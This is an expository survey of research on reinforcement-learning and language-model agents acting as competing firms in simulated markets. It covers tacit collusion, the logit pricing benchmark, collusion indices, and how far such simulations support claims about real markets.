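# Learning Agents as Competing Firms: Emergent Strategies in Simulated Markets and Their Value as Evidence

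## Background: firms as learning agents and what a simulation can show

Since the late 1990s, economists and computer scientists have studied competition by simulating small markets in which a program runs each firm. Each program is a learning agent. It sets a price, a quantity or an investment, observes the resulting profit, and shifts towards the more profitable choices. When several agents learn in the same market at once, computer scientists call it multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each agent's profit then depends on what the others are currently doing, and recognisable strategies can emerge that no programmer wrote. Some of these emergent strategies look like price wars, and others look rather like cartels. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) note in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* that competition authorities in France, Germany, Japan and elsewhere have published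 papers on algorithms and competition.

### A market with two bakeries

Take a village with two bakeries and a hundred customers a day. A loaf costs €1 to make, and each morning each bakery charges either €3 or €4. At equal prices they split the customers. If one is cheaper, it gets ninety of them. One bakery's daily profit is then:

| | Rival charges €3 | Rival charges €4 |
|---|---|---|
| **It charges €3** | €100 | €180 |
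| **It charges €4** | €30 | €150 |

A learning agent starts without this table. It has the prices and its own takings, and has to find out the rest by trying.

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is the formal model of such a market. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, brought it into the field because the older framework allowed only one adaptive agent and treated all others as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, define the game by five items: the agents, the situations (states) they can face, the actions open to each, a reward function that gives each agent's immediate payoff for every state and combination of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state. In the village, the agents are the bakeries,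 the actions are €3 and €4, the rewards are in the table, and the state is yesterday's pair of prices. The transition rule is trivial because today's prices become tomorrow's state. It matters more where firms hold stock or invest, since a bakery that buys a second oven today starts tomorrow in a different situation.

The village is a repeated game, the special case of a Markov game in which the profit table never changes. Yesterday's prices affect today's only because the bakeries remember them. The village is also what *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information* calls a general-sum game, meaning that the rewards can add up to any number. If one bakery's gain were always the other's loss, they could not both gain by colluding.

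A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. "Charge €4 if both bakeries charged €4 yesterday, otherwise charge €3" is a policy. To compare policies, an agent needs a way to add up profits over time. Usually it discounts future profits, so that profit *t* days from now counts for δ^t of its value, where δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.9, €100 tomorrow counts as €90 today.

A best response is the action or policy that earns a firm the most, given what the others do. On any single day, €3 is the best response to either price. A shop charging €3 earns €180 instead of €150 if its rival charges €4, and €100 instead of €30 if its rival charges €3. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no firm can gain by changing only its own strategy, and the only one for a single day is for both shops to charge €3. The monopoly outcome is what a single owner of both shops would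 choose. Here that means charging €4 at both, which brings in €300 a day in total, compared with €200 when both charge €3.

Tacit collusion means prices that stay above the competitive level without an agreement, because rivals would respond to a price cut in a way that makes it unprofitable. The policy quoted above is enough to produce it. If both bakeries follow it, each earns €150 a day forever, worth 150/(1 − δ). A bakery that drops its price to €3 earns €180 that day, but its rival then charges €3 permanently, and the most the bakery can earn from the next day on is €100 a day. Its total is then worth 180 + 100δ/(1 − δ). Holding the price is better once δ exceeds 0.375. At δ = 0.9, holding is worth €1,500 and cutting €1,080. A bakery with δ = 0 would cut at once, and so would a patient one whose rival had no memory, since the rival would not respond to the cut.

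The repeated market therefore has one equilibrium in which both bakeries charge €3 every day and another in which both charge €4. More generally, as Bichler and colleagues summarise the Folk Theorem, a standard result on repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of payoffs in equilibrium. So equilibrium analysis alone does little to predict the price customers will pay. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used simulation to find out where learners end up, because interacting reinforcement learners form random processes so complex that analytical results seemed out of reach.

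Several learners together can also teach one another, which a single learner cannot do. Shoham and colleagues give a small game in which one player has a move that is better whatever the opponent does, yet earns more by repeatedly playing the worse one, because the opponent adapts in a way that benefits both. They conclude that learning cannot be separated from teaching. Similarly, a bakery that keeps its price at €4 through a few bad days may be teaching its rival.

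### Where the idea came from

The early work came from IBM. Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000), in *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, expected billions of programs to trade with people and one another, and wanted to predict how they would behave together. They simulated a market with five sellers, each following a fixed pricing rule, in which half the buyers compared every price. Sellers that computed the most profitable reply to current prices undercut one another in endless cycles and earned 0.0337 each, where a perfect cartel would have earned 0.05. Sellers with a cruder rule, which moved the price in one direction until profit fell and then reversed, earned 0.0387. But a single seller using the first rule against four using the cruder one earned 0.0690, so the first firm free to change its rule would have switched.

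They then let two sellers learn by Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation. The two earned 0.1254 and 0.1171, compared with 0.0892 each for two best-reply sellers. One had learned to end the price war early by cutting its price sharply, after which the other returned to the monopoly price. *Pseudo-Convergent Q-Learning by Competitive Pricebots* (Kephart and Tesauro, 2000) examined this lopsided outcome, in which the policies never quite settle. *Pricing in Agent Economies Using Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Tesauro and Kephart, 2002) extended the work to three market models and found that learning raised profits and damped or eliminated price wars. The paper presents these effects, which benefited the sellers, as an improvement.

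Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, used Q-learning for a different purpose, to model how firms learn. Their simulated firms chose quantities instead of prices and generally learned to collude, though seldom fully. Most of this literature looked at outcomes such as price levels, but Calvano and colleagues examined the agents' strategies. They found that their pricing agents punished a price cut for a limited time and then gradually returned to the high price.

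The other tradition behind learning firms is agent-based economics, which simulates an economy from many individual households, firms and banks, each following its own rules. Modelers usually keep those rules simple and write them by hand, because they are interested in what the population does. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with multi-agent reinforcement learning, where researchers study the learning itself and usually don't require agents to resemble real decision-makers as long as they earn reward. Simulations of learning firms draw on both fields, and it isn't always clear which field's standard a given study is meant to meet.

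### What the simulated firm stands for

Waltman and Kaymak and the IBM group use the same learning method, but their simulated firms represent different things. Waltman and Kaymak's firms stand for companies run by people, and the learning method is a hypothesis about how managers adjust. The IBM group's firms are programs that a company could install, so only the market is a model.

A study that uses its agents as stand-ins for people has to defend the way they learn. Shoham and colleagues call this the descriptive agenda and ask for strong justification of the learning process, for instance from laboratory experiments. In one such experiment, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) had people play firms in a quantity-setting market without telling them how profits depended on quantities. The players became highly competitive within 50 periods, had begun to change course by period 100, and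 eventually restricted output to strongly collusive levels. The agents of Calvano and colleagues also end up colluding, but they typically need hundreds of thousands of repetitions to finish learning, though their prices start to rise much earlier. The human players also seem to have begun by imitating whichever rival earned most, which a program that registers only its own profit cannot do. A Q-learner may therefore be a passable model of how such people end up behaving, but it looks like a poor model of how they get there or how fast.

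Treating the agent as deployable software avoids that problem but raises the question of whether any firm deploys it. Calvano and colleagues chose Q-learning partly because it is popular among computer scientists, and they concede that little is known about the programs firms use. Bichler and colleagues find little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing. If no firm runs the program, it is again a stand-in, this time for other software. Results under one reading also can't be assumed to hold under the other. Kephart and colleagues warned against applying intuitions about human traders to software, which they called a "new species of economic agent", and the same caution applies to using results about software to draw conclusions about people.

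The word "model" adds to the confusion because economists and reinforcement-learning researchers use it differently. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that a model in economics is a set of claims about preferences, beliefs and constraints that data could contradict. In reinforcement learning, a model is a transition rule and a reward function, in effect a simulator. The bakery market is a model in the reinforcement-learning sense, but barely one in the economic sense, because nobody has checked whether any real village resembles it.

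### What a study may claim

The most modest claim a simulation can support is that something can happen, for example that pricing software can reach collusive prices without instructions or communication. One clean case is enough to establish such a claim. Calvano and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept, and accordingly let their agents learn for as long as necessary. They ran 1,000 sessions for each set of parameters, which rules out a fluke of the random draws but does not show how common collusion is among real markets, because those sessions all simulate the same market.

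A comparative claim says that something happens more under condition A than under condition B. The evidence for it is two sets of runs that differ only in that condition, with enough different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random draws) to distinguish the difference from chance. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) gives two examples. Seemingly collusive outcomes become more likely when firms' learning programs choose their prices more in step with one another. A longer period of trial and error can make such outcomes less likely, although earlier work had sometimes linked more experimentation to more collusion. As the second example suggests, an effect can reverse in a different setting, so a comparative claim needs to be tested again with the rest of the market changed.

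It helps to have a prediction from outside the simulation about the direction of a change. Johanson and colleagues built a world in which agents learn from scratch to produce, barter and eat fruit, then shifted supply and demand. Production, consumption and prices largely moved as introductory economics predicts. These simulations are probably most useful for comparative claims. The level of a simulated price depends on many choices that the researcher could have made differently, but the direction of a change is more likely to hold across those choices.

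A forecast is a claim about what will happen in a particular market and by how much, such as that margins at two particular petrol stations will rise by a tenth if both install a given product. It needs demand and costs estimated from that market, the actual software or something very close to it, and a record of correct predictions about outcomes the modellers had not seen when they fixed the model. Matching known figures is much weaker evidence, because a modeller can keep adjusting the model until it fits them. None of the simulations described above has such a record of correct predictions.

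### Internal and external validity

A study has internal validity if its simulation supports the conclusions drawn from it. The standard example of a study where this is in doubt is Waltman and Kaymak's, in which firms choose how much to produce. The firms restricted output, which raises prices, and Waltman and Kaymak call this collusion. But Calvano and colleagues point out that the firms restricted output even more when they ignored the future and had no memory. Under those conditions, a bakery in the village example would cut its price at once. A threat of retaliation can't keep prices high among such firms, so persistent high prices may simply mean that the firms failed to learn what was good for them.

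The two sides disagree partly about what counts as collusion. Waltman and Kaymak count it as a merit of Q-learning that it can explain collusion where firms have no means of punishment, while Calvano and colleagues reserve the term for prices held up by a scheme of reward and punishment. Calvano and colleagues also argue, on practical grounds, that firms would soon discard software that grossly fails to optimise. *The Illusion of Collusion* is less dismissive of high prices that arise without such a scheme. It shows that firms running independent price experiments with textbook methods can often arrive at seemingly collusive prices, and treats this "naive" collusion as a matter for regulators. Customers pay the same either way, but a price that rests on a mistake is likely to end sooner than one that rests on a credible threat, because nothing deters a rival that learns to undercut it.

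External validity, the degree to which a result also holds for real firms, improves little with more computing. Rawat uses the term "simulator omnipotence" for the freedom to vary anything and generate millions of runs at almost no cost. Those runs can make a researcher very sure of what happens in the simulated market without making that market any more like a real one. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports one of the usual differences from real markets, which is that almost all the studies give every firm the same algorithm. Shoham and colleagues noted the same habit in the wider field twenty years earlier, along with a preference for two players.

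Researchers disagree about whether such simplification weakens a finding of collusion. Bichler and colleagues argue that if collusion fails to appear in the simple repeated pricing game, it may be even less likely in messier markets, and that if it does appear, this strongly indicates that it may occur in messier markets too. These claims are in tension, because if messier conditions make collusion harder, finding it in the simple game is weaker evidence that it would occur elsewhere. Dorner (2021) supports this more cautious reading, arguing that simple markets let researchers use simple algorithms, which avoid many of the problems practitioners face with real ones, and that those problems could especially hinder learning to collude.

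How serious the objection is depends on the claim. It undermines a forecast almost completely. A comparative claim can still hold if the effect has the same direction in harder simulated markets, which researchers can build to check. The objection does not weaken a claim about what is possible in the simulated market. But a claim that software a firm could install may learn to collude still requires evidence that the learning works at the speed and noise level of a real market.

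## Building the market and its benchmarks

The customers in the bakery village buy bread whatever it costs, so only the short list of allowed prices stops a cartel from charging €40. A more useful market needs customers who can choose not to buy. Calvano and colleagues took such customers from a standard pricing game with logit demand. Several later studies reuse this game with the same parameter values, so it has become something like a common standard for the field.

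### How customers choose

In the logit game, the share of customers who buy from firm *i* is

q_i = exp((a − p_i)/μ) / (Σ_j exp((a − p_j)/μ) + exp(a0/μ))

Here p_i is the firm's price, a is the quality of the products, a0 is the appeal of buying nothing, and μ measures how much customers' tastes differ. The sum runs over all firms. Each option's share is its weight divided by the total weight of all options. The standard version has two firms, with a = 2, a0 = 0, μ = 0.25 and a cost c = 1 per unit. With these values, a firm that is cheaper than its rival by 0.25 attracts about 2.7 times as many customers. As μ approaches zero, everyone who buys goes to the cheapest firm.

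This formula rules out some strategies. The customers have no memory, so a cheap introductory offer can't win their loyalty. They also see every price, so a firm gains nothing by making its offer hard to compare. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, point out that demand becomes dynamic when switching is costly or when goods can be stored. A researcher interested in loyalty pricing has to build one of these features into the market, because training can't produce the strategy without it.

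### The benchmark prices and the temptation to undercut

A firm's profit is (p_i − c)q_i. Raising the price slightly earns more on each unit but loses customers, and in the logit formula the share falls at the rate q_i(1 − q_i)/μ. The gain and the loss balance when

p_i − c = μ/(1 − q_i)

At a Nash equilibrium, this condition holds for both firms. When both charge 1.473, each has 47.1% of customers, and 0.25/(1 − 0.471) is about 0.473, which matches the margin. Each firm earns 0.473 × 0.471, or about 0.223.

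A single owner of both products loses a customer only when that customer buys neither, so the condition becomes p − c = μ/(1 − 2q). The solution is a price of 1.925, at which each product has 36.5% of customers and earns 0.3375.

If one firm charges 1.925, the other firm's most profitable price for a single period is 1.662. This price comes from applying the first condition again, with the rival's price fixed.

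| | Price | Share of customers | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each firm at the Nash price** | 1.473 | 47.1% | 0.223 |
| **Each firm at the monopoly price** | 1.925 | 36.5% | 0.3375 |
| **Firm that undercuts** | 1.662 | 62.2% | 0.412 |
| **Firm that is undercut** | 1.925 | 21.7% | 0.201 |

If the rival would respond to the cut by charging the Nash price forever, the calculation is the same as in the village example. Holding the price is worth 0.3375/(1 − δ), and cutting it is worth 0.4117 + 0.2229δ/(1 − δ). Holding is better when δ exceeds (0.4117 − 0.3375)/(0.4117 − 0.2229), which is 0.39. At the standard δ of 0.95, holding is worth 6.75 and cutting 4.65, so patient firms have good reason to hold the price if they believe the threat. The calculation does not show that learning agents will arrive at such a threat, and Calvano and colleagues never observed permanent punishment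 in their experiments.

### The collusion index

The collusion index places an outcome on a scale where 0 is the Nash benchmark and 1 the monopoly one. Researchers compute it either from prices or from profits, and the two versions give different numbers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, use prices:

index = (p − 1.473)/(1.925 − 1.473)

Their 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents averaged 0.668 on the price version of the index, which corresponds to a price of 1.473 + 0.668 × 0.452, or 1.775. If both firms charged exactly that, each would earn 0.322, and the profit version of the index would be 0.87. The profit version is higher because profit rises steeply just above the Nash price and flattens out near the monopoly price. The profit index of 0.85 that Calvano and colleagues report for their representative experiment therefore describes nearly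 the same prices as 0.668 on the price version, although it looks like far more collusion.

Above the monopoly price, the price index keeps rising while the profit index falls. *Who Leads and Who Collects* uses a four-firm version of the game, with a Nash price of 1.331 and a monopoly price of 2.054. When a small GPT model ran all four firms, the average price was 2.62. That gives a price index of 1.78, but a profit index of −0.15 because so many customers had stopped buying. A reader who saw only the profit index would mistake this for fierce competition, even though customers were paying more than a cartel would have charged.

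In the same study, markets run by a DeepSeek model had a mean profit index of 0.24, but half of them had settled near the Nash price and half well above it, so the mean describes neither group. A market average also doesn't show how firms divide the gains. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2025) therefore uses a mean that gives uneven outcomes a lower score. Two firms with indices of 0.1 each score 0.1, while a pair with 0 and 0.2 scores 0.05.

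Calvano and colleagues' agents choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between about 1.43 and 1.97, a range centred midway between the benchmarks. An agent that picks from these prices at random therefore has an average price index of 0.5 before it has learned anything. Neither benchmark price is on the list, and two firms that both charge the first price above Nash have a profit index of about 0.12, so a small positive index may just reflect the spacing of the prices.

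The index also doesn't show what keeps prices where they are. Calvano and colleagues attribute the high prices to learned punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced those prices and the drop that follows a price cut, but they reject the explanation. The index can't settle the dispute, because both sides agree on the prices.

### Costs, capacity and the number of firms

Both firms in the standard game have the same constant cost, so a cartel only has to agree on a price level. If their costs differ, the firms must also agree on how to divide the gains. When Calvano and colleagues lowered one firm's unit cost from 1 to 0.5, the profit index fell only from 0.85 to 0.76, and the less efficient firm gained proportionally more from collusion.

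The standard game also has no capacity limits. The undercutting firm in the table immediately goes from 36.5% of customers to 62.2%, an increase few hotels or airlines could serve. Friedrich and colleagues kept the logit values but gave each seller enough stock to serve, on average, 440 of every 1,000 customers per period. The Nash price rose to 1.693, because a firm gains little by attracting customers it can't serve, while the monopoly price stayed at 1.925. With stock for only about 365, the number each seller serves at the monopoly price, the two benchmarks coincide and the index is undefined because its denominator is zero. Tight capacity also limits punishment, since a firm that has sold out can't fight a price war.

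Adding firms makes undercutting more tempting. With four firms at the monopoly price of 2.054, each earns 0.201, but one that cuts its price to about 1.605 earns 0.355. The threat of permanent Nash pricing then deters undercutting only if δ exceeds 0.56, compared with 0.39 for two firms. Calvano and colleagues found that the profit index fell from 0.85 with two firms to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. The index fell partly because learning became harder, since each agent's table of values grew from 3,375 entries with two firms to more than 750,000 with four while experimentation stayed limited. When they let three firms experiment more, the index rose to nearly 0.75.

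Adding firms does not always have a steady effect on prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports price increases of 22% with two patient language-model agents, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Such percentages are hard to compare because the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices also changes with the number of firms. In the logit game, the monopoly price is 31% above the Nash price with two firms and 54% above it with four.

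### What firms decide and what they see

Letting simulated firms decide something besides price can reverse the effect of their coordination on customers. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulate two sellers that set a price and bid for the sponsored position at the top of a search page. Some customers look no further than the top positions. Both sellers would benefit from higher prices and cheaper advertising, and in the simulation Q-learning agents learned to bid less. When many customers find searching burdensome, the saving on advertising outweighs the incentive to raise prices, and prices end up below the competitive level. A study that recorded only prices would miss the coordination on bids.

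A second product also lets firms divide the market by specialising in different products, which they can't do with only one. *Institutional AI* (2026) sets out to replicate a simulation in which language-model firms sell several commodities and divide the market this way.

Retaliation depends on what a firm can observe. In the standard logit game, each agent sees both firms' prices from the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. Calvano and colleagues also ran the game without this memory, and profits fell to little more than the spacing of the allowed prices would produce by itself. With several firms, an agent that sees every rival's price can respond to a particular firm, but one that sees only total output can't tell which rival expanded, so it can retaliate only by hurting everyone.

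### What firms are rewarded for and what bankruptcy costs

The usual reward is a firm's own discounted profit. If a researcher rewarded the firms' combined profit instead, any cartel that appeared would have been programmed. The discount factor, δ, matters roughly as theory predicts. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the profit index had dropped to 0.16 when δ was 0.35, just below the theoretical threshold of δ = 0.39.

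A deadline changes the incentives again. Friedrich and colleagues give sellers 20 periods to sell their stock, after which it is worthless. Nobody can punish a price cut in the last period, so firms should compete then. But if they will compete in the last period anyway, a cut in the period before goes unpunished too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. In theory the only equilibrium is competition throughout. The agents colluded anyway, with an index of 0.43 for one learning method and 0.23 for another. Agents of the second type undercut each other as the deadline approached, so they seem to have learned to compete in the last period or two but not to extend the reasoning to earlier ones.

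Firms in the standard game can't go bankrupt, which rules out predatory pricing, where a firm accepts losses to drive out a rival. The lowest price on Calvano and colleagues' usual list, 1.43, is well above the unit cost of 1. They also tried a list that reached just below cost, but a firm gains nothing from selling at a loss if its rival can never leave. They let one firm enter and exit, but at random, so its rivals couldn't force it out. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, two of the 20 all-GPT markets ended with prices below cost, and the firms kept operating.

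Predation becomes worthwhile in the standard game if each firm pays a fixed cost of 0.15 per period and leaves for good when its cash runs out. A firm that charges 1.00 makes no margin and loses 0.15 per period. Its rival's best reply earns 0.069 before the fixed cost, so the rival loses 0.081. Once the rival has gone, the survivor can charge about 1.80 and earn 0.552 before the fixed cost, compared with 0.3375 for each firm in a perfect two-firm cartel. At δ = 0.95, a price war that ends within nine periods is worth more to the survivor than belonging to that cartel forever. The war ends that soon if the rival starts with less than about 0.7 in cash.

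The researcher must also decide how heavily to penalize an agent for going bankrupt. If its rewards just stop, bankruptcy limits its losses, so an agent in trouble has little reason to avoid reckless gambles. A large penalty may instead produce firms that give in to any threat. Some of the boldness or caution in the results therefore comes from the penalty the researcher chose.

### Quantities and investment

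In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and total output determines a single market price. A firm that stops colluding produces more, which lowers the price for every firm, including itself, but doesn't directly take customers from its rival. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) adds a second decision, investment that lowers a firm's production cost.

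In the two-firm market, the price is 300 divided by total output. A firm's unit cost is 1 if it invests nothing and 0.5 if it invests the maximum of 15. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 150 units and invests the full 15. The price is then 1, and each firm earns 150 × (1 − 0.5) − 15 = 60. The market has no monopoly benchmark because customers spend 300 in total whatever the firms produce, so a cartel could always earn more by producing less and charging more. The collusion index, which is 0 at the Nash equilibrium and 1 at monopoly, therefore can't be calculated, and results have to be reported as multiples of the Nash price.

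Deshpande and Jacobson used language models, mainly GPT-4, to run the firms in experiments between August 2024 and March 2025. Against a rival that always played the Nash strategy, GPT-4 settled on that strategy in all three runs. It did the same against a rival that always played the best response to the previous period. But when two GPT-4 firms competed in nine runs of 300 periods, they often cut output well below the Nash level, sometimes to half of it. Average prices ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the Nash price. In a market of five unequal firms, prices averaged 12% to 32% above the Nash price. The four larger firms held back output, while the smallest, with a 5% market share, produced more than its Nash quantity and at times earned over twice its Nash profit.

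Investment stayed close to the maximum throughout, but this is weaker evidence than the paper suggests that the models could optimise and were therefore restricting output on purpose. At Nash output, the last unit of money invested saves 2.5 in production costs, and full investment remains the best choice until a firm's output falls below 60 units. The decision is easy, and it isn't strategic, because the benefit lasts one period and can't be used to intimidate a rival. Each model's prompt also stated that the model had last produced 150 units with full investment, at a price of 1, which is the Nash equilibrium. That hint may partly explain why the models settled there against a passive rival.

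Deshpande and Jacobson also show that, from any point in the two-firm runs, firms playing best responses would have returned to the Nash output in about three steps. This shows that the firms could have reached the competitive outcome, but not that the models had identified it and selected a different one. A more direct test would be to force one firm to expand its output and see whether the other retaliates.

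### When the benchmark itself is hard to compute

The competitive benchmark in the logit game is a single price, but when investments have lasting effects, the benchmark must be a complete plan for pricing and investment. In the framework that Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe, firms set prices each period and also make investments that change their future capacity or quality. The usual benchmark is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's strategy depends only on facts that affect current or future profits, such as every firm's current capacity, and not on past prices. In the logit game, this restriction rules out all threats based on remembered prices, so the only equilibrium is the Nash price in every period.

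To find such an equilibrium, a researcher guesses the strategies of all firms but one, computes the best plan for the remaining firm in every possible situation, and repeats this for each firm until no plan changes. The number of situations grows rapidly with the number of firms and the variables that describe each one. If each firm can have ten levels of capacity, two firms produce 100 situations, five produce 100,000 and eight produce 100 million. If quality also has ten levels, two firms produce 10,000. *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (2010) notes that this growth makes the equilibrium infeasible to compute in many practical problems.

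More computing power would not solve every problem. Aguirregabiria and colleagues report that when firms decide whether to enter or leave a market, an equilibrium may not exist unless firms can randomise. A market can also have several equilibria, and then the index has no unique zero. *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* (2026) obtains an essentially unique equilibrium, but only for two firms that choose whether to stay in the market, not how much to invest. It must also exclude equilibria in which the technologically superior firm leaves and the weaker one stays.

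When no benchmark is available, researchers can replace some learning agents with firms that follow a known rule, as Deshpande and Jacobson did with best responses, and measure how far prices move. They can also compare prices in the same market with and without memory, or with patient and impatient firms, though this doesn't show how far either price is from the competitive one.

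## Training the firms

Firms in a simulated market start with no strategy, and in most of this literature they learn one through Q-learning. This method uses a table with a row for every situation a firm can observe and a column for every price it can charge. Each entry is an estimate of the total discounted profit the firm will earn if it charges that price in that situation and always charges the price with the highest estimate afterward.

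### How one entry changes

In each period the firm finds the row for the current situation, charges a price, and observes its profit and the next situation. It then revises the one entry it used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate, α, sets how much weight the latest experience gets relative to the old estimate, and δ is the discount factor. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, and the entry for charging roughly the monopoly price is 5.00. The firm and its rival both charge that price, and each earns 0.3375. The highest entry in the row for the new situation is 5.10. The value based on the latest experience is therefore 0.3375 + 0.95 × 5.10, or 5.1825, and the new entry is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × 5.1825, or about 5.027.

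If the rival had instead undercut to about 1.66, the firm would have earned only 0.201. With a best next value of, say, 4.90, the entry would have fallen to about 4.978. The firm has no separate model of its rival, so a price war changes its behaviour only through small revisions like this one.

The revisions are slow. The correct value would be 6.75 if both firms charged the monopoly price forever, and the update above closed 0.027 of the 1.75 gap to that value. A higher α would speed this up, but Calvano and colleagues note that a firm with a high α too quickly forgets what it has learned, especially while it is still experimenting a lot.

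### Random exploration

A firm that always picked the highest entry in the row might never try a good price whose starting value was low. So with probability ε it ignores the table and picks a price at random. Usually ε shrinks over time. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, ε equals e^(−βt) in period *t*, with β = 0.000004. The share of random choices falls from 100% at the start to 67% after 100,000 periods, 14% after 500,000 and under 2% after a million. On this schedule, random exploration alone visits each entry about 20 times, which reduces the weight of its starting value to about 4%.

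Exploration also makes it harder for the firms to learn to collude. Frick (2026) points out in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that a rival that prices at random can't punish anyone, so the best response to it can't be a collusive strategy. The firms need a long period of random choices to fill their tables, then a long period with few random choices in which each can learn how the other responds. One firm's experiments also add noise to the other's profits.

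When exploration fades, the firms learn mostly about the situations their own habits produce. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that entries for other situations kept their starting values or were based on only a few visits. The choice of starting values can therefore affect the results. When Calvano and colleagues set them all very high and switched random exploration off, each price the firms tried earned less than its starting value, so they systematically tried the others and learned to collude almost perfectly. Starting values based on a rival that always charges the Nash price gave some of the lowest profits, though the profit index stayed above 0.70.

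### Why rivals break the guarantee

Q-learning provably finds the best policy for a single learner in an environment that doesn't change. The main conditions are that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation and that exploration gradually fades.

A second learner breaks the assumption of an unchanging environment, a problem computer scientists call non-stationarity. A firm might record a good value for a high price while its rival is still choosing at random. When the rival later learns to undercut, that entry is out of date. The firm corrects it and lowers its own price, which makes some of the rival's entries out of date too. Each firm's table therefore mixes profits earned against several past versions of the other firm.

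Training no longer guarantees that the firms will settle on stable strategies, or that those strategies will be best responses to each other if they do. Researchers have to check both after training.

### The founding experiment

Calvano and colleagues let the firms learn anyway and checked the results afterward. Two firms competed in the standard logit market, each choosing from 15 prices and remembering only the previous period's prices. A session ended when neither firm's preferred price had changed for any of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices in 100,000 consecutive periods, or after a billion periods. Nearly all sessions met the first condition, typically after 400,000 to several million periods.

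They repeated this for 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which exploration fades. The average profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90 for every combination, so the high prices did not depend on one particular setting. In the main experiment, with α = 0.15, the index was 0.85 with two firms and lower with three or four. In about half of the sessions, both firms were playing best responses in the situations they actually reached, and on average a firm gave up only 0.2% of its profit by not playing a best response.

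The high prices have replicated well. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs, whose price index averaged 0.668 with a standard deviation of 0.184. Prices within one standard deviation of the mean range from about 1.69 to 1.86, well above the Nash price.

### When the table grows too large

The standard two-firm table has 3,375 entries, 15 for each of the 225 situations. If the firms remember one more period, the table becomes 225 times larger, with 759,375 entries. Allowing 100 prices instead of 15 in the standard table gives it a million entries. Adding stock levels or several products would make the table too large for any training run to visit every entry.

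Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which takes the situation as input and produces estimated values or a price. Each update to the network also shifts the estimates for similar prices and situations, whereas a table treats prices of 1.70 and 1.74 as unrelated, so the firm learns nothing about one from experience with the other.

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the same values as the table and trains repeatedly on stored experience. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly and limits how much each update can change it. Actor-critic methods use one network, the actor, to choose the price and another, the critic, to estimate the value of that choice.

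Frick used one of these, soft actor-critic, in the standard logit market. The algorithm learns how much to experiment in each situation, so it can experiment less where the best price is already clear. Some pairs of firms reached collusive prices within 50,000 periods, while firms using tables needed about a million. But across 100 seeds the profit index ranged from 0.10 to 0.60 and averaged about 0.30, below the 0.40 that firms would get by pricing at random. Even a high average profit would have been weak evidence of collusion here.

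*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compares tabular learning with two deep methods, DQN and PPO, using 20 runs for each. In the logit market, both deep methods ended close to the Nash price, while tabular learning led to higher and more varied prices. This counts against the common argument that if simple programs collude, sophisticated ones will collude even more.

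Frick, however, reports that PPO in the same logit market reached a profit index above 0.80 within about 5,000 periods, by charging high prices whatever the rival did. The same method therefore gave nearly competitive prices in the study by Deng and colleagues and nearly monopolistic ones in Frick's. Deng and colleagues' agents chose from 15 prices, while Frick's market allows any price in the range, but it is unclear whether this explains the gap. A claim about what PPO does in a market should probably be read as a claim about one implementation of it. More generally, Rawat warns that outside tabular settings these methods lack general convergence guarantees even for a single learner, and can settle on a poor policy without any warning sign.

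### Whose experience each firm learns from

The firms described so far learn independently. Each updates its policy from its own profits and treats its rivals as part of the environment. This ignores the non-stationarity caused by rivals' learning, but it resembles competition between firms that keep their data to themselves. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a study of carbon prices and the power sector, cites this resemblance in favour of independent PPO. Firms can still observe one another's public prices, as they do in the logit market.

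A researcher can also train one policy on the experience of all the firms and let every firm use it. The closest real case is a software supplier that trains one pricing program and sells it to competing shops. Deng and colleagues point to third-party pricing tools on Amazon and eBay, and to travel sites that offer pricing software to hotels. Their simulated firms had identical settings but learned separately, which is more like shops that buy the same product and let it adapt to their own data. A shared policy, by contrast, changes for every firm at once. If it starts setting higher prices, no firm keeps the old price and takes customers from the others, so prices might rise without any threat of retaliation.

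In centralised training, critics receive information from all firms. Two examples are MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO, and MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), in which each firm's critic receives every firm's observations and prices. After training, each actor uses only its own firm's observations. When a critic's inputs include rivals' actions, changes in their behaviour no longer appear as unexplained changes in the market. Independent competitors would have to exchange confidential data to train this way, so the method better describes a company that owns several brands or a supplier that pools its clients' data.

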